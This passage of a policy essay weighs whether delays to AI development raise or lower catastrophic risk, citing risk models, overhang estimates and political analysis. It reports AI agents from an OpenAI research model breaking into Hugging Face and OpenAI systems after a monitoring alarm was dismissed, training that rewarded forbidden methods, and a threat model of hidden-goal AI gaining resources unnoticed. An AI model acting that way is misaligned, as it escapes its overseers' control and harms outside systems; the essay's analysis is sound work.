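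Grace had guessed that convincing the ten most relevant heads of AI labs would produce a decent slowdown. Several now say they are convinced, but the results are modest. Stan reports that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after the Hugging Face incident. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) describes Anthropic's main step, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares the company to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who needs to stop but only slows from 90 kilometers an hour to 85. Even if a takeoff took six more generations of models, which Häggström considers optimistic, the waits would total only 84 days.

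In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. He would resume only if that failed, and then as slowly as the United States could without losing to China. He thinks it will take many years to make the risk very small, even with AI's help. Amodei thinks the right choices could make it very small but doesn't say that this requires a deal with China. Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts his optimism more than he argues for it.

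The value of an accidental delay, which none of them is writing about, depends on the question they disagree about. If a year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce the risk, a three-month delay could provide between an eighth and a quarter of the time needed, but only one fortieth if the work takes ten years.

Accidental delay may also lower risk less than deliberate delay. Rules that keep AI out of offices, for example, don't interrupt research. Anthropic has put off a large training run by six weeks, but Lifland calculates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because research continues in the meantime. By contrast, he expects that waiting 14 days before using each new model to help with research would delay the main milestones by two to four weeks.

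Lifland also wants a pause to convince China that the United States is serious. Delaying American data centers over water and power bills doesn't show Chinese officials whether Washington would accept limits on its own models. A government could also keep a deliberate pause in place until developers had shown that their models were safe, whereas a permit freeze ends when the permits are granted, regardless of progress in safety research.

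## Why delay might raise catastrophic risk

People who oppose AI over jobs or power bills don't choose which part of AI development they slow. They might hold back data centers while research continues, or limit public use while companies keep using the same models internally. The work that continues could leave the world in more danger than if nobody had resisted.

### A faster takeoff after a pause

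An overhang builds up when developers have to stop using a resource that keeps improving. Suppose a government stops AI research for a year, but factories keep making chips and developers keep installing them. When the ban ends, developers have far more compute than when it began, so they then advance faster than they would have without the extra chips.

The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, quantifies this with a scenario in which a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months, compute doubles every six months, and quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. The first row of the table applies his formula to a one-year pause at the start of the takeoff. The other rows use the same formula with fewer chips arriving during the pause.

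| Chips during the pause | Length of takeoff after the restart | End of takeoff, compared with no pause |
|---|---|---|
| Quadruple, as they would have anyway | 11 months | 5 months later |
| Double | 14 months | 8 months later |
| Stay the same | 18 months | 12 months later |

If chips keep arriving at the usual rate, pausing research for a year delays the end of the takeoff by only five months. People then have 11 months to react once research resumes, instead of the 18 they would have had without a pause.

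Whether that makes a catastrophe more likely depends on where the danger comes from. Gan writes the chance of catastrophe per month as

(*h* + *k* × *v*) × e^(−*S*),

where *h* is the danger of having a model of a given capability for a month, *k* is the danger of each unit of progress, *v* is the speed of progress, and *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If a developer moves twice as fast, the monthly danger from progress doubles but lasts half as long, so the total from that source stays the same.

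Under this assumption, an early pause lowers the risk even if nobody learns anything about safety. The developer spends an extra year with a fairly weak model and then less time with each of the stronger ones. In the scenario, which starts from a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a one-year pause at the beginning lowers that chance by 4.7 percentage points. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the chance, because the developer spends the pause with a much more dangerous model.

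Critics of pauses doubt that rapid progress is harmless. When progress jumps, developers have less time to find and correct one model's faults and use that model to check the next. Each step would then be more dangerous when taken quickly, and Gan accepts that a fast catch-up could add risk if so.

Most of today's resistance wouldn't produce a jump like the one in the first row. A moratorium on data centers slows the installation of chips, which is closer to the last row. Chip factories might also cut back because, according to Fortune (2025), investment in advanced chipmaking depends on AI's economic promise. Leicht, in *Press Play To Continue*, expects a national ban on building data centers would crash the AI market. He also sees little or no overhang today, because researchers have been finding new methods about as soon as there were enough chips to use them.

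AI software can keep improving while construction is frozen. Suppose a developer's chips normally double each year and its software efficiency triples, so effective compute grows sixfold. A freeze then stops the growth in chips for one year. If all the missing chips arrive within three months of the freeze ending, on top of the normal growth, effective compute triples in that quarter instead of rising by 57 percent. In practice the catch-up would be slower, because the delayed projects would compete for the same electricians and turbines. The jump would also only return the developer to its old path. The risk of an overhang therefore supports lifting a construction freeze gradually, but it is a weak argument against imposing one at all.

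### Slower progress without more safety

A gradual slowdown also makes people live with dangerous models for longer. Gan tests several rules based on AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*. One reserves minimum shares of a developer's compute for customers and safety research. In the scenario, this rule cuts the share left for capability research from 50 percent to 7.7 percent and stretches the takeoff from 18 months to 30. If safety research achieved nothing, the rule would raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Another rule makes developers do their research with older models, which slows the last and most dangerous part of the takeoff. Under the same assumption about safety research, it would raise the chance of catastrophe by 16.8 points.

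Safety research probably helps. Gan tries ten sets of assumptions about how it works, and the minimum shares lower the risk in all of them, by 15 to 71 points. The effect of the rule about older models ranges from a 36-point reduction to a 12-point increase. Gan's inputs are invented, but the difference is plausible because the minimum shares move compute into safety research early, while the other rule mostly adds time near the end.

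A shortage of data centers doesn't move any compute into safety research. If a company responds by cutting its safety work, the result could resemble Gan's bad case.

### Models that only their makers can use

Rules about who may use AI at work don't apply to a model that is still being tested, and tests can go badly wrong, as the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the main driver of the break-in was a research model that only OpenAI could use. A monitoring tool had raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation didn't need to stop. OpenAI also found that its training had sometimes rewarded models for getting results by methods they weren't supposed to use.

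Other companies have had similar failures. Axios reports that Anthropic and Meta said their models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies and wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the companies' findings.

In the July incident, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack before it knew who was behind it (Fortune, 2026). The same agents had also broken into some of OpenAI's own systems. If they had stopped there, the public would have had to rely on OpenAI to reveal it.

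In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) explain that oversight weakens when a model stays inside a company, because it doesn't get the user complaints, tests by outside researchers and press coverage that a public model does. An internal model may also have fewer safeguards and more power, such as permission to change the company's code or start training runs.

As of January 2026, the laws studied only partly addressed this. California and New York required quarterly summaries about internal use, but not the underlying test data, and neither state defined "extensive" use. A company would file four such summaries during a 12-month takeoff. A proposed federal law could punish a company only if it released its model to outsiders.

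Limits on release can widen the gap between the AI that companies use internally and the AI available to the public, even when their purpose is safety. After the July incident, OpenAI postponed the release of Astra while it reviewed its safety practices. Astra was already speeding up OpenAI's own work before its release. Regional delays can have a similar effect, because they don't slow the researchers already using a model inside the company. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, which covers 375 model releases, notes that companies have sometimes released models late in those regions or not at all.

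In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) describe two ways that keeping AI models inside a company could lead to catastrophe. An AI with hidden goals could do the company's AI research and use the access this gives it to gain resources unnoticed. Or the company could gain so much economic and political power from its internal models that democratic institutions could no longer restrain it. The researchers also expect companies to have more and more reason to release less, because a company that automates its research first can use its lead to get further ahead.

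One clear advantage of keeping a dangerous model inside a company is that criminals can't use it. Even without political resistance, there would be a gap between the models companies have and the ones they sell, since companies test models before selling them. Resistance makes this gap more dangerous mainly if it gives companies a reason to stop selling their best models but doesn't hinder their research. So far, companies have needed the revenue from selling those models.

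Opponents of data centers could use their influence to narrow the gap. Stix and colleagues suggest that governments could offer companies access to energy in exchange for information about their internal models. Texas will decide on many permits in 2027, but none of Hinojosa's published demands is about AI models.

### How far behind the rivals are

A delay could also help a less careful developer catch up. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. Comparisons of public models leave out those that American companies have not released, so the real gap may be larger.

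A six-month lead doesn't disappear after a six-month halt if the follower has been learning from the leader. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long a leader could stop before the follower caught up:

catch-up time = lead × (1 + *u*) × ln(1 + *u*) / *u*,

where *u* is the follower's progress from copying divided by its progress from its own research. If half of the follower's progress comes from copying, a six-month lead lasts about eight months. If four-fifths does, it lasts about 12. The follower slows down as it approaches the leader, because it has less left to copy.

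These estimates suggest that the delays seen so far are unlikely to change who leads. The Texas permit freeze set national construction back by at most 17 days, a small fraction of even the shortest lead in the AI Futures Project's range. But delays can add up and shrink a lead, and a takeoff could make a small lead much more valuable. In Gan's scenario, a follower with as many chips as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12.

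Slowing one country can raise the danger for everyone even if that country stays ahead. In the same scenario, a monthly limit on risk in the leading country makes its own developers safer but raises the worldwide chance of catastrophe. So does a rule requiring them to do research with older models. Both rules slow the leader late in the takeoff, when the follower can catch up, with models that are very capable but less safe.

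But Gan also finds a large benefit if the leader pauses alone. If both countries race, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent. If the leader pauses for 12 months and continues its safety research, the chance falls to 29 percent, almost as low as the 27 percent if both pause. This result relies on the generous assumption that the first country to finish the takeoff ends the danger from the other, perhaps by defending everyone against it. Without that assumption, the risk is 79 percent even after both countries pause for two years. Gan also assumes, without evidence about any particular country, that the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.

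A local permit fight doesn't move research chips to safety work, so it wouldn't bring the benefit of Gan's pause. It might not reduce the United States' lead much either, because a follower that relies on copying slows down when the leader does.

Leicht worries more about where AI companies would go. He argues that if only the United States paused, chips, money and researchers would eventually gather elsewhere, perhaps in a country where voters have less influence. Even with an international treaty, a single country that refused to join could attract the industry. Barnett favors restraint but agrees that a country that slows down alone risks falling behind. He also points out that a few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, which gives governments a practical way to limit where new chips go. Leicht replies that supply chains move over time, so export controls would work better for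 a short pause than for a long one.

### Defenders who have to wait

AI that helps attackers find security flaws can also help defenders find them. In July, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), OpenAI argued that advanced models could help security teams find and fix weaknesses before attackers found them. OpenAI sells such models and was explaining its own role in the breach, but Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, made a similar case, calling for "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere."

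His company had just had trouble getting that access. Fortune reports that Hugging Face tried to fight off the attack with an American model, but the model's safeguards against misuse in hacking got in the way, so it used an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai instead. The safeguards were the developer's own choice, not the result of political resistance, but the case shows that a restriction meant for attackers can hinder the people they are attacking.

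A required delay before release could have the same effect on a larger scale. Suppose attackers use open models that trail the best public closed models by four months. Defenders who can buy the closed models have four months to repair their software before attackers get similar tools. If a law delays the closed models by four months for testing and open models keep arriving on schedule, defenders lose that advantage.

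Defenders could keep their advantage despite a delay, for two reasons. Open developers learn from released models, so later releases might delay them too. A government could also let trusted defenders use a model during testing, much as Anthropic first gave its Mythos-class model to a handful of organizations. That works well for a large bank or a power company, but a small hospital probably wouldn't get access. Rules that limit how accountants or therapists use AI have little effect on when defenders or open developers get new models, so the argument that delay raises risk applies mainly to broad limits on release.

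Delays in release also make it harder to learn from ordinary use. Suppose a developer finishes a better model every two months, and a government stops all releases for eight months. When releases resume, the public jumps from the first model to the fifth. Schools, banks and police have no experience with the three in between, and independent safety researchers haven't been able to study them. Some faults might become obvious only when millions of people start using a model much more capable than the last one they used.

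Gradual release is a poor way to learn about a fault that could kill millions of people the first time it appears. Developers have to look for such faults before release. The July incident shows that testing at that stage can find serious faults, although that test did harm outside the laboratory. For less extreme dangers, frequent small releases give people a better chance to adapt.

### When jobs crowd out safety

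Resistance over jobs could use up the political effort needed to limit frontier development. In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues that people worried about extinction are among the weakest members of the coalition behind the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez moratorium. Other members worry about work, inequality and the environment. When the coalition has to compromise, he expects it to keep limits on deployment and give up limits on internal development or rules for other countries.

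Leicht thinks election timing makes a pause in only one country more likely. Politicians who want to campaign on having stood up to technology companies can pass a national law much faster than they can negotiate a treaty, so they would pass the law and promise to deal with China later. Leicht considers a one-country pause the worst kind for safety, so if safety advocates won only that part of what they want, the result could be worse than no pause at all.

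He also thought the moratorium would make moderate politicians less willing to regulate AI, because they could look sensible just by rejecting it. He writes that within hours of its introduction, moderate Democrats including Mark Warner and John Fetterman were attacking it with phrases such as "idiocy" and "China First". Many Democrats won in the midterms after criticizing data centers, which is some reason to doubt his broader prediction.

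California is another counterexample because it regulated both. It passed SB 53, which covers the most capable models, in 2025 and its package of labor laws a year later. But Congress passes far fewer laws, and a party that promised voters lower power bills may feel it has dealt with AI once it delivers them.

Better-aimed proposals already exist. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States and China jointly develop guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. It also wants Congress to ensure that companies can build data centers in America. These policies would mean monitoring AI research closely while letting construction go ahead, which is nearly the reverse of what most local opponents are asking for. Leicht prefers to start with reporting requirements and whistleblower protections, then develop independent auditing, and only then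 write narrow rules for the problems that auditors find.

### A backlash that governments can't control

Leicht has also warned that AI could bring down governments. People who expect to lose their work and don't trust their institutions may turn to erratic movements that offer simple solutions, and those movements could break up alliances and disrupt trade. A government fighting for survival is a poor partner for an agreement on AI, and a war would give every country a reason to rush AI development.

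This argument supports slowing the use of AI at least as much as it opposes slowing it. Leicht blames unrest on rapid change that offers people nothing in return, and he thinks threatened workers should have a real political outlet. Strikes, licensing laws and local votes can provide one.

Resistance could still make unrest worse if it worked for several years and then collapsed. If a law protected every job in an occupation for five years and then failed, employers could lay off about as many people as they would have without the law, but all within a year. Something similar happened to London's printers when Murdoch moved his newspapers to Wapping.

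Other countries may also react badly, especially if they know a rival has more powerful models but can't buy or test them, and so have to guess what they face. Leicht fears that a government expecting an enemy to gain a decisive advantage from AI might strike first, with sabotage or even war. He compares this to 1914, when, in his account, Germany went to war because it feared Russia's growing military industry.
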